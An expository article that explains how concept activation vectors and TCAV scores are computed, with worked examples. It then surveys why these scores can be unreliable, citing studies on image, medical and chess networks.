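# Reliability failures of concept activation vectors

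## How a concept activation vector is built and what its score claims

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction inside a neural network that stands for an idea people have a word for, such as "striped", "red" or "female". Researchers compute it from a few dozen example inputs. They then measure whether shifting the network's internal state slightly in that direction raises or lowers one of the network's outputs. This second step is called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced both steps, and people have since applied them to image classifiers, medical systems, chess programs and language models.

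Kim and colleagues wanted an alternative to saliency maps, which mark the pixels of a single image that most affect the output. A saliency map may highlight the ears in one photograph of a cat, but it does not show whether ears matter for cats in general, and the user cannot choose to test ears. With TCAV, the analyst picks the concept, supplies pictures of it, and gets one number for a whole class of images. The network needs no retraining, and the concept need not be among the labels it learned. But this freedom means that much of what goes into the number comes from the analyst rather than the network.

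### From striped pictures to a score

The standard example concerns an image classifier and zebras: does the classifier's "zebra" output depend on stripes?

An image classifier passes a picture x through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the previous layer's list. The list at one chosen layer is the picture's activation, written a(x). The remaining layers turn a(x) into one number per class, called a logit, and the network then converts the logits to probabilities. The logit for zebra is written h(a(x)).

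1. Collect a concept set, here pictures of striped things. Kim and colleagues sometimes used as few as 30 pictures per concept, taken from an image search engine.
2. Collect a negative set to contrast it with, usually random pictures.
3. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at the chosen layer. Many image networks arrange a layer's numbers in a grid with several channels, and the analyst flattens the grid into one long list.
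4. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The points exactly at the threshold form a flat boundary, and the list of weights is a vector at right angles to it (its normal vector). Scaled to length one and pointing towards the striped side, this is the CAV, v.
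5. Take a fresh pile of pictures, this time of zebras. For each one, compute the gradient of the zebra logit, ∇h(a(x)), which records how fast the logit changes as each number in the activation changes. Then take its dot product with the CAV.

The result of step 5 is the concept sensitivity of that picture:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

In the language of calculus this is a directional derivative, the limit of [h(a(x) + εv) − h(a(x))] / ε as ε shrinks to zero. If S(x) is positive, a tiny step in the "striped" direction raises the zebra logit for that picture. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this happens:

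TCAV score = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) gives the usual interpretation of the score. A score near 1 means that the concept pushes the output towards the class, a score near 0 means that it consistently pushes the output away, and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect. A low score is therefore easy to misread as a sign that the concept has no effect. Any two sets of images, even random ones, yield a vector, so Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV many times and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

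The researchers' results on two widely used image networks mostly matched common sense. Stripes mattered for zebras, red for fire engines and the Siberian husky concept for dogsleds. The method also rated "female" as highly relevant to the class "apron", which the researchers took as evidence of bias in the network.

### Five zebras in two dimensions

Real layers have thousands of numbers, but an invented layer with two is enough to show how the vector is built. Suppose three striped pictures have activations (5, 4), (6, 4) and (5, 6), and three random pictures have (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The analyst uses a support vector machine, the default in the original TCAV software. This linear classifier puts its boundary in the middle of the widest gap between the two sets. The closest striped and random pictures are at (5, 4) and (1, 1), so the boundary is perpendicular to the line joining them.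 The step from (1, 1) to (5, 4) is (4, 3), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives v = (0.8, 0.6). All six pictures fall on the correct side of the boundary.

The example next uses five zebra pictures, each with its own gradient. For picture A, the sensitivity is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2. The last column of the table is for a second CAV, explained below.

| Zebra picture | Gradient of the zebra logit | S(x) with v = (0.8, 0.6) | S(x) with v′ = (0.6, 0.8) |
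|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| B | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| C | (1, −1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| D | (−1, 1.5) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| E | (−3, −1) | −3.0 | −2.6 |
| **TCAV score** | | **0.8** | **0.4** |

With v, four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8, and an analyst would normally report that stripes support the zebra class. Yet the average sensitivity is slightly negative, because picture E's −3.0 outweighs the other four combined. The score doesn't reflect this because it counts how many sensitivities are positive, regardless of their size. Kim and colleagues noted this and said one could instead use a measure that takes size into account.

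Captum, an open-source library of interpretability tools, computes both the sign count and the magnitude score. Its magnitude score is the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the sum of the absolute values of all sensitivities. For the five zebras, this gives 2.6 / 5.6, or about 0.46, which is below the neutral point, while the sign count of 0.8 is above it. The two scores are closer in the sample output in Captum's documentation, where the sign count is 0.58 and the magnitude score is 0.66.

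*E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that sign counting can only produce a score of 1 or 0 when everything above the chosen layer is affine. The logit is then a weighted sum of the activation plus a constant, h(a) = w · a + b. Its gradient is w for every picture, so S(x) = w · v is the same number for the whole class, and either every picture counts as positive or none does. This is the usual situation at the last pooling layer of common image networks such as ResNet and Inception, where a single fully connected layer follows. A score of 1 there shows only that w · v is positive, however small, even though it looks like unanimous agreement among hundreds of pictures.

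The second CAV in the table comes from replacing the random picture at (1, 1) with another random picture at (2, 0). The closest pair is now (2, 0) and (5, 4), and the line between them has direction (3, 4), so the CAV becomes v′ = (0.6, 0.8). The new boundary, like the old one, puts all six pictures on the correct side. The network and its gradients are unchanged, but the values for pictures B and C change sign and the score drops from 0.8 to 0.4.

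How different are the two vectors? The customary measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(v, v′) = (v · v′) / (|v| |v′|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The two CAVs have a cosine similarity of 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. The score halved even though this is close agreement by most standards.

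The example is contrived. Each set has only three pictures, so each picture counts for far more than it would in practice, and three of the five zebras have sensitivities close to zero. But Wenkmann and Garreau trace much of the instability of real TCAV scores to borderline inputs like these, whose sensitivities change sign under very small changes to the CAV.

Whether a cosine similarity is high depends on the size of the layer. In a layer of 16,384 numbers, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.01 of zero. A value of 0.3 between two CAVs is therefore far higher than chance would produce, although the vectors are still about 73 degrees apart.

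Kim and colleagues also used the same measure to rank pictures by how closely their activations line up with a CAV. When they ranked pictures of stripes against a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because of the suits and ties in the CEO pictures. They recommend such rankings for spotting bias in the examples. The ranking is also an early sign that a CAV can capture more than the concept its label names.

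### Readable and used

The procedure produces two numbers. The linear classifier's accuracy on held-out pictures measures whether the concept can be read from the layer. The TCAV score concerns whether the output responds to the direction found.

Kim and colleagues used the classifier's accuracy to estimate where in a network each concept becomes available. Colours were easy to classify at every layer, while objects and people became easier to classify in higher layers. *FastCAV* (2025), which presents a way to compute CAVs with less computation, likewise treats poor separation as a sign that the network has not sufficiently learned the concept. It defines a learned concept as one whose pictures are separable from random ones. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports that the classifiers typically reach 80 to 95% accuracy in practice.

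High accuracy is tempting evidence that the network uses the concept, but it cannot be, for a reason visible in the formulas. Accuracy depends on the activations and on the labels of the two sets. The function h, everything the network does after the chosen layer, does not enter into it. Go back to the six pictures in the plane, and suppose that the gradient of the zebra logit is (3, −4) for every zebra. The classifier is still perfect. Yet every sensitivity is 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, so a small step towards "striped" does nothing at all to the output. (The TCAV score would be 0, since no sensitivity is strictly positive, and an incautious analyst would report that stripes count heavily against zebras.)

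Trained networks can carry information their task doesn't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained a classifier to predict the tense of new sentences from the network's activations. For their simplest network, this classifier was right 82.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% for a network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

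This is partly because these networks started from pretrained word representations, which already contained tense. When the researchers started from random ones, accuracy fell to little above 60%, but it was again about the same with and without the restriction on tense. In a further test, they inserted a letter at random into half of a set of artificial strings. The letter was irrelevant to the task, but their classifiers could still detect it from the activations well above chance. These classifiers were small nonlinear networks, so the percentages do not transfer directly to CAVs, but the argument does.

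The TCAV score comes closer to measuring whether the network uses the concept, because it involves h. But it gives only the share of the class's inputs for which an infinitesimal step along v would raise the class output. It doesn't establish that v is the direction of stripes, or that any actual change to a picture would move the activations that way. Nicolson and colleagues illustrated these limits with a network trained on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, in which triangles were the only shape that could be red. The concept "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although the network recognised striped triangles of every colour and so was unlikely to be relying on red.

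### What people have used the scores for

A wrong answer would do the most harm in medicine. In the paper that introduced the method, Kim and colleagues tested a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can destroy sight, from photographs of the retina. For the most severe grade, the signs doctors look for scored high. For the mildest grade, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade also scored fairly high, and the network tended to overrate mild cases. Based on these scores, the doctor who advised the team said she would like to tell the network to give that sign less weight.

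Researchers later applied concept activation vectors to skin cancer, breast cancer and the microscopic study of tissue. *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* found that "polyp" scored 1 for abnormal images and 0 for normal ones with each of 20 pairs of example sets. This makes medical sense, because every abnormal image in the test set contained a polyp and no normal one did. For the same reason, the result can hardly separate polyps from anything else that marks an image as abnormal.

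*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) uses CAVs to look for misleading cues in newer models that take both images and text. A second model scores how strongly each concept appears in each image. A linear regression from activations to those scores gives the CAV, and directional derivatives rank the concepts by importance.

The best-known scientific use of the method is a study of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether its activations still encode human chess concepts. They took concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and wrote 116 more, such as forks and pins. For each concept, they trained a linear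 predictor on the activations at each layer, typically using about 100,000 positions. Many concepts could be predicted from the activations, and more accurately as training went on. The predictor for Stockfish's overall score of a position explained more than 75% of the variation in that score from the tenth layer upwards, once AlphaZero was well into its training.

This is evidence about readability. McGrath and colleagues call a high score "only a proxy of concept encoding" and note that a predictor may have learned something that merely correlates with the human concept. They also ran the same regression on the raw board and on random targets. These checks show that the network's computation adds something beyond the raw board and that the predictors do not fit arbitrary numbers, but they cannot rule out that a predictor relies on a correlated feature instead of the concept.

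The follow-up *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) instead searched AlphaZero for vectors representing concepts absent from human games, and four of the world's top grandmasters then studied positions chosen to illustrate them. A new concept has no established human definition to check the vector against, so confidence in the vector depends heavily on the method used to find it.

### Choices, and three meanings of "reliable"

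Before computing any of these numbers, the analyst must choose a concept set, a negative set, a classifier, a layer, a random seed and a statistical test. Published work differs on all of them. *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024) defined six medical findings in two ways, once with whole retinal photographs and once with everything around the finding masked out. Either is a reasonable way to represent a finding such as a haemorrhage. For the negative set, some researchers draw random images, and others use images that an expert has labelled as lacking the concept. The classifier may be a support vector machine or logistic regression, though some analysts train no classifier and instead subtract one set's mean activation from the other's. In Captum, the user chooses the layers. The seed fixes the random draws, which studies repeat different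 numbers of times. Kim and colleagues typically trained 500 CAVs per concept, Aslam and colleagues trained 30, and the retinopathy study used 20 negative sets.

With so many choices, "is the score reliable?" could mean at least three things.

- **The same result on a rerun.** The analyst keeps the network and every setting, changes only the random draws, and gets nearly the same score. Wenkmann and Garreau describe the failure: 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, so that a concept seems to matter in the morning and not in the afternoon.
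- **The same result under other reasonable choices.** A second analyst, with different striped pictures or a neighbouring layer, reaches the same conclusion.
- **Agreement with what the model does.** The score is high when the network's output really does depend on the concept in the way claimed, and not otherwise.

Success on one of these is weak evidence for success on the others. Fixing the random seed makes a result perfectly repeatable. Averaging over hundreds of random negative sets is a more legitimate way to make it repeatable, but it doesn't vary the concept pictures. A score can even stay stable under every change of setting and still be wrong about the network. For example, if all the available striped pictures also show grass, each new CAV will tend to pick up grass as well as stripes, and the analysts will still agree with one another.

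Testing a score with reruns and alternative settings takes only computing time. Checking it against what the model does requires knowing by other means what the network depends on, as Kim and colleagues roughly did in a test with captions printed on the images. An analyst studying a network that grades retinas usually lacks that knowledge and hopes to get it from the score.

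## Which examples stand for the concept

The analyst first chooses the concept set, which determines what the CAV means. The calculation doesn't use the word "striped", so the vector also includes whatever else the striped pictures share, such as a background, a camera angle or a place in the frame. Nicolson and colleagues found a harmless case among CAVs for outdoor objects, where "hedge" was one of the CAVs most similar to "sidewalk". They attributed this to the many hedges pictured next to a path or road.

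A little algebra shows how quickly two vectors with the same label can drift apart. Take the simplest kind of CAV, the difference between the mean activations of the two sets. Suppose the concept itself shifts the mean by a vector c, and whatever else comes with it in one analyst's pictures shifts it by a further vector k₁. In a second analyst's pictures the concept comes with other things, which add k₂. Then

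v₁ = c + k₁ and v₂ = c + k₂

If c, k₁ and k₂ are at right angles to one another, and k₁ and k₂ are both r times as long as c, the cosine similarity of the two CAVs is

cos(v₁, v₂) = 1 / (1 + r²)

The two vectors' cosine similarity is 0.5 when r = 1, an angle of 60 degrees, and only 0.1 when r = 3, even though both contain the concept in full.

### The same 32 concepts from two collections

Values that low occur in practice. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) learned the same concepts twice, once from each of two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). Both collections are part of Broden, the dataset that concept studies most often use. The network was a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, trained on Places365 to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or corn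 field.

The researchers picked 32 concepts common enough in both collections. For each concept they trained two logistic regressions on the activations of the network's second-to-last layer, one with ADE20k and one with Pascal. They trained on 60% of each collection, tuned on 20% and tested on the remaining 20%. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random image with the concept above a random image without it. Guessing gives 50%, and 58 of the 64 classifiers scored above 80%.

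| Concept | AUC, ADE20k | AUC, Pascal | Cosine similarity of the two CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 96.6% | 93.0% | 0.267 |
| Person | 92.2% | 92.1% | 0.253 |
| Chair | 90.5% | 89.6% | 0.034 |
| Sofa | 95.9% | 91.2% | −0.009 |
| Rock | 92.6% | 82.8% | −0.024 |
| **Mean of all 32** | **92.0%** | **88.1%** | **0.087** |

The paper's main text gives the mean cosine similarity as 0.078, but the 32 values in its supplement average 0.087, so the lower figure appears to be an error. Either way, the two vectors for a typical concept are about 85 degrees apart. Only ceiling, person and floor have similarities above 0.2.

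Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is a difference in what the collections contain. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's, though dog isn't one of the 32 concepts. Frequency can't fully explain the result, because chairs are about equally common in both collections (16.7% of ADE20k and 13.5% of Pascal) and the two chair vectors still have a cosine similarity of only 0.034. A more likely explanation is what surrounds each object. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little else, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Walls therefore appear with different things in each collection, and the two "wall" vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.027.

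Other kinds of concept-based explanation also changed with the collection. In one test, the researchers explained each scene class as a weighted list of the concept labels that best predicted it. The top concepts for "corn field" were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, and tire, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal.

### What a cosine near zero proves

Two vectors can be 85 degrees apart without either being wrong. Suppose pictures with a concept have activations near (1, 1) and pictures without it have activations near (0, 0). The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both separate them perfectly, although their cosine similarity is 0. Real layers often spread a concept over many numbers, so many different vectors can separate the examples, and small differences in the data can determine which one a classifier learns.

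The difference between the vectors can still make the TCAV score unreliable. For an input whose gradient is (1, −1), the first of these vectors gives a sensitivity of 1 and the second gives −1. More generally, if two vectors are θ degrees apart, a gradient in a random direction gives them sensitivities of the same sign with probability 1 − θ/180. At 85 degrees this is 53%, close to chance. Real gradients are not random, and if a class depends heavily on the concept, both vectors should give sensitivities of the same sign. If the dependence is weaker, the signs could agree or differ. At the second-to-last layer of a ResNet, where a TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, one analyst could then report a score of 0 and another a score of 1 for the same class. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors and not the TCAV scores, so their experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

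However, the cosine similarity of two random directions in the layer's 512 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so 0.087 is about two standard deviations above zero. By this rough measure, 14 of the 32 concepts have vectors that are clearly more alike than chance would make them. For the other 18, the cosine similarity is within the range expected for unrelated directions.

Two more measurements would help explain the gap between the vectors. The first is the similarity of two vectors learned from separate halves of ADE20k. If these were also far apart, sampling noise would explain much of the gap, and the choice of collection would explain less. The second is how well each vector works on the other collection. If the ADE20k "sofa" vector also picks out Pascal's sofas, the two classifiers detect the same concept in different ways. If it doesn't, it has learned something specific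 to sofas in ADE20k. The published AUCs can't distinguish these two cases because they measure each vector on its own collection.

### Hard concepts and easy classes

A CAV can also be poor because the layer hardly encodes the concept, or because the concept set has too few examples to find it. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared how well a linear classifier recognises concepts with how well a network recognises the classes those concepts are supposed to explain. They used normalised average precision, which is higher when a classifier ranks the right images first and is comparable between rare and common concepts. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the Places365 scenes. The gap was wider on a dataset of bird species, at 2.3% for concepts such as plumage features and 65.9% for the species.

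These figures can be this low alongside AUCs of around 90% because average precision is a harsher test when a concept is rare. If one image in 365 contains a bathtub, a classifier that finds 80% of the bathtubs and wrongly flags 10% of all other images will be right about only about 2% of the images it flags.

The researchers then looked at another method, which explains a prediction by breaking it down into concepts. It explained "bathroom" by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. All five were harder to learn than "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, against 39.9% for toilet and 11.1% for bathtub. Each of the ten scenes they examined had at least one concept among its top five that was harder to learn than the scene. If a network recognises bathrooms much more reliably than bathtubs, it probably doesn't identify bathrooms by their bathtubs. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend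 using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, though they consider this necessary but not sufficient.

The comparison somewhat favors the classes, because the networks had trained on them directly, while some concept classifiers had little more than ten positive examples. A concept such as a bathtub may also fill only a corner of the picture. A low score therefore does not necessarily mean that the network lacks the concept, since the concept set may be small or difficult. In either case, the CAV represents the concept poorly.

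### Whether a CAV finds its own concept

A direct way to test a CAV is to check whether it picks out new examples of its concept. In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) did this with three image networks and 20 ImageNet categories, some of which share a body part, such as the fins of great white sharks and tiger sharks. They trained a "fins" CAV on the VGG16 network, sorted the test images by how closely their activations matched it, and measured the share of shark images that it retrieved.

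Over 50 random seeds, the CAV retrieved 18.35% of the shark images on average, with a range from 1% to 41%. Sharks made up two of the 20 categories, so picking the same number of images at random would find about 10% of them. A CAV for "tail" retrieved 51.92% of the cat images on average, with a range from 18% to 86%.

The researchers' remedy was to move the two sets of examples further apart before training the classifier. They changed every input x slightly, in the direction that raises the network's output for the class k it already predicts:

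x_new = x + ε · sign(∇h_k(x))

Here h_k is the network's output for class k as a function of the input, and ε is a small number. The classifier then has a wider gap in which to place its boundary. They also combined the weights of ten classifiers into one vector. Average recall for fins rose to 76.83%, and the range over seeds narrowed to 66–83%. In ResNet-18 it rose from 43.89% to 62.34%.

But the new vector may not be better at detecting fins. The test counted every shark image, whether or not a fin was visible, and the remedy pushes each concept picture towards its predicted class. If many of the fin pictures showed sharks, the remedy would make them more shark-like, and the vector could get better at detecting sharks but not fins. Images of finned animals other than sharks would be a better test. The original CAV's low result may also exaggerate the problem. The published algorithm begins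 with "random tensors" as negative examples, and if these were noise rather than photographs, the original CAV could have separated the two sets without learning much about fins.

### Where in the picture the concept sits

A CAV also depends on where the concept appears in the example images. When a layer's activations form a spatial grid with several channels, the CAV has a separate weight for each channel at each position. If the stripes in the concept set are always on the right, activations on the left do little to distinguish the concept set from the comparison set. Their weights therefore stay near zero, and the CAV represents "stripes on the right".

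Nicolson and colleagues make this visible by putting the CAV back into its grid and computing the length of the weights at each position (i, j), which they call the spatial norm:

S(i, j) = √( v(i, j, 1)² + v(i, j, 2)² + … + v(i, j, D)² )

A CAV on a grid with two positions and two channels might have weights 0.6 and −0.8 on the left and 0 and 0 on the right. Its spatial norms are then 1 on the left and 0 on the right. The concept sensitivity multiplies each weight by the matching part of the gradient, so the gradient on the right cannot affect it. Averaging the weights at each position would obscure this difference, because the average on the left is only −0.1.

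To test how this affects TCAV scores, the researchers trained a network to classify their synthetic shapes, including some classes that depend on position, such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, CAVs for stripes on the left and for stripes anywhere both got high scores. CAVs for stripes on the right often got scores that did not differ significantly from those of random vectors.

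These results are all correct, because this network does treat the two sides differently. Nicolson and colleagues suggest using one-sided CAVs to find out whether a network does so. But a one-sided CAV made by accident can mislead an analyst. If the stripes in the analyst's example pictures happened to be on the right, the analyst could conclude that the class has nothing to do with stripes.

The effect also appears with photographs. The researchers greyed out either the middle or the edges of their concept pictures. For the class "anemone fish", at least one concept scored above the random baseline with one set of pictures and below it with the other. The effect was weaker in a vision transformer, a type of network for which they could not draw spatial norms.

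An even average map of spatial norms doesn't show that any particular CAV has an even map. For ordinary striped photographs, the average over many CAVs was even, but each CAV had its own uneven pattern. Position also doesn't explain much of the gap between ADE20k and Pascal, because the layer in that experiment comes after ResNet-18 has averaged its activations over all positions.

### What better concept sets can repair

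Ramaswamy and colleagues mainly advise choosing concept pictures that resemble the network's training data. Their quick check is to erase the network's last layer and retrain it on the probe dataset, using the network's original predictions as targets. If the retrained network cannot reproduce those predictions, explanations built from these images won't capture them either. The scene classifier reached 75.7% agreement with its original predictions using ADE20k and 63.7% using Pascal, so ADE20k was the better choice by this measure. A bird classifier reached 89.3% with bird pictures from the dataset it was built for. A drawback of this advice is that if the training photographs nearly always show hedges beside roads, concept pictures that resemble them will too.

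The concept's position in the example images is easier to control. A CAV for "dark borders" in skin images responded mostly to the top edge, so Nicolson and colleagues randomly flipped the concept images horizontally and vertically. The classifier became more accurate, but the CAV's spatial norms hardly changed. Flipping also assumes that orientation carries no meaning, which is false for chest X-rays because the heart is normally on one side.

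Would more pictures help? Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept examples for image, tabular and text models and for CLIP, which links images with text. Larger sets generally made the CAV and the concept sensitivities steadier. TCAV scores improved less smoothly, since borderline inputs can still change sign. The reason larger sets help is easy to see when the CAV is a difference of means. With M concept pictures and N negative ones, all drawn independently, its total variance is

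T₊ / M + T₋ / N

where T₊ and T₋ measure how widely the activations in each group vary. Wenkmann and Garreau put the average Broden concept at about 50 examples. With 300 negatives and equal spread in both groups, the concept pictures would cause about 86% of the variance. Adding negatives, which are cheap, can't reduce that part.

However, as M grows with more pictures from the same source, the vector converges to c + k₁ from the algebra above, which still includes all the accompanying features. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a larger set can still represent the concept badly. The experiment with ADE20k and Pascal supports their warning. Its classifiers trained on thousands of images per collection, but their vectors were still nearly at right angles to each other.

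Better sources therefore help more than bigger samples, but they take work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that labelling data for even one concept can take substantial human effort, and that the method only works for concepts people can define precisely. Some researchers now generate the examples instead. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) uses 200 synthetic images per concept from each of several image generators. Its prompt for objects specifies few background distractions but also the object's natural setting, so an image of a boat would still include water.

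Matched pairs deal with the background more directly. For *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), the researchers generated about 100 scenes per concept and had an image model edit each one in two opposite directions, so that the two versions would differ only in the concept. They then averaged the differences in activations. In the notation above, both versions contain the same k, so it largely cancels and leaves c. Any other changes the editing model makes do not cancel. Edits to depth, size and position often went wrong, so the researchers had to use other image models for those.

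Generated examples also make it harder to notice a bad vector. *What are They Thinking?* (2026), which builds concept datasets for language models, used one model and one prompt to write all its examples, including the test set. Its researchers caution that the resulting accuracy may be misleading, since subtle patterns in the generated text could reveal the label. Test examples from a different source would expose such a shortcut, as would testing the ADE20k vectors on Pascal.

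## Which examples stand for its absence

A CAV points from the negative set towards the concept set, so it depends on both. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) includes this dependence in its definition and calls the result a relative vector, from one concept to another. Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024) similarly say in *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* that positive and negative examples together define the concept, though only indirectly. But researchers usually name the vector after the positive examples alone.

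The dependence is easiest to see when the CAV is the difference between two mean activations. Let μ_C be the mean activation of all the pictures the analyst might have drawn for the concept set, and μ_N the mean of all those the analyst might have drawn as negatives. On average, the mean of a random sample equals the mean of its source, so

expected CAV = μ_C − μ_N

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) derived this result in *Concept Activation Vectors* and warned that CAVs can depend strongly on a "rather arbitrary" choice of negatives, which a manipulator could exploit. The result also applies to other ways of computing a CAV. For sets of equal size, the FastCAV vector is exactly half the difference of means. Ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, gives nearly the same direction when the penalty is strong.

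If the analyst keeps the concept set but draws the negatives from source N′ instead of N, the expected CAV changes by μ_N − μ_N′, which doesn't depend on the concept. Larger samples or hundreds of retrainings won't remove this shift as long as every negative set comes from the same source.

The concept sensitivity shifts too. For a picture whose gradient is g, and leaving out the positive factor that scales the CAV to length one,

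S(x) = g · μ_C − g · μ_N

The sensitivity is positive when the mean of the concept examples lies further along the gradient than the mean of the negative examples, so it becomes negative if the negative examples happen to lie further along on average.

### Similar vectors for unrelated concepts

Suppose two concepts, A and B, have nothing in common. Their mean activations are at right angles to each other and to the mean of a negative set N that they share, and all three means have length L. The dot product of the two CAVs has four terms, and three of them are zero:

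(μ_A − μ_N) · (μ_B − μ_N) = 0 − 0 − 0 + L² = L²

Each CAV has a squared length of 2L², so their cosine similarity is L² / (2L²) = 0.5. The three means form an equilateral triangle, and the two CAVs are the sides that start at N, 60 degrees apart. If each CAV had its own negative set and all four means were at right angles to one another, the cosine similarity would be 0.

The same thing happens whenever both concept sets differ from the negatives in some common way. If this common part is r times as long as each concept's own part, and all the parts are at right angles, the two CAVs have a cosine similarity of r² / (1 + r²). Using random noise as the negative set, as Schnoor and colleagues did in an experiment on the concept "blue", is an extreme case. Every concept picture then differs from every negative by being a photograph. If that difference is three times as long as each concept's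 own part, the CAVs for "blue" and "striped" have a cosine similarity of 0.9.

Random pictures can push the similarity the other way. In their network for coloured shapes, Nicolson and colleagues found that CAVs for concepts that exclude each other, such as red and blue, often had negative cosine similarities. They attribute this to the network, which has encoded the fact that each shape has only one colour, and they conclude that the "red" vector also means "not blue" and "not green". But the subtraction can produce the same pattern by itself. Suppose red, green and blue have mean activations of equal length at right angles and are equally common among the negatives. The negative mean is then the average of the three, and the "red" CAV is proportional to

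2μ_red − μ_green − μ_blue

Its cosine similarity with the "green" CAV is −0.5. Nicolson and colleagues trained classifiers instead of subtracting means, so their values may differ from this one. But concepts at right angles can have CAVs with a similarity of 0.5 or −0.5, depending on the negative examples. A reader who doesn't know the negatives can't tell how much of a similarity comes from the network.

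### Two negative sets for a melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues found a medical case in which the negatives made the scores impossible to interpret. They started from a 2023 study by Yan and colleagues that used CAVs in skin cancer diagnosis. Because that study's data are not public, they built a similar case by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on the ISIC 2019 skin images to tell melanoma from other lesions. The model reached an AUC of 0.91.

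The concepts came from derm7pt, a collection in which experts have labelled 12 clinical concepts. For instance, blood vessels in a lesion can be regular, irregular or absent. The researchers labelled three more concepts by hand that have nothing to do with disease but could mislead a network: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. For each concept, they used 70 images and chose random negative sets with 30 different seeds, which gave 30 CAVs.

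| Concepts | Negative set | Accuracy of the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Random images | 50–65% |
| Medical | Images labelled "absent" | 60–75% |
| Rulers, dark corners, dark borders | Random images | 80–90% |

Some of the medical classifiers trained with random negatives did little better than guessing, possibly because random pictures of skin lesions often contain the concept. If a fraction p of the negatives contain it, no classifier can tell those negatives from the concept set, so accuracy can't exceed 1 − p/2 when the two sets are the same size. This ceiling is 80% when 40% of the negatives contain the concept, and it falls to 65% only when 70% do, so contamination can hardly be the only cause. In the difference-of-means form, contamination multiplies the expected CAV by 1 − p, which leaves its direction unchanged but makes the sampling noise larger relative to its length.

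With the "absent" negatives, the CAVs for concepts with opposite meanings were often each other's nearest neighbours. The CAV for regular vessels had a zero or negative cosine similarity with every other concept's CAV except the one for irregular vessels, where it was 0.11. This pattern disappeared with random negatives. The problem was not apparent from the TCAV scores. Many medical concepts had consistent scores across layers with either negative set, and irregular and atypical features scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect.

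Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negative set caused it. They judged neither set of medical scores meaningful. The random negatives produced vectors that barely separated the concepts, and the "absent" negatives produced ones that did not seem to represent their labels.

A similarity of 0.11 is small, and it may have a simpler cause, since regular and irregular vessels are both vessels. Let e be the shift in mean activation caused by visible vessels of any kind, and suppose regularity adds f and irregularity subtracts it. The two CAVs, measured against pictures without vessels, are then e + f and e − f. Their dot product is |e|² − |f|², which is positive whenever e is longer than f. The vector labelled "regular vessels" would then mostly represent the presence of vessels. That is a correct result of the comparison with pictures that have none, but it provides little information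 about regularity.

The two negative sets gave similar scores, but this does not rule out a shared bias, because both comparisons used the same 70 concept pictures. Irregular features are signs of melanoma, so the pictures that show them probably include more melanomas than either negative set. A vector that points partly towards melanoma will tend to raise the melanoma logit whether or not the network relies on vessels.

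The ruler scores were inconsistent between layers, even though the ruler CAVs classified well and the researchers used the same random flips as for dark borders. The score was above the random baseline in layer 3.4 and below it in layer 4.2, which would suggest that rulers counted towards melanoma in one layer and against it in the other. The baseline is the mean score of CAVs trained to separate two sets of random images, and is usually near 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues drew no conclusion about rulers, because the accuracies in the two layers differed by less than 1% and so gave no reason to trust one layer over the other.

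### Stripes compared with dots

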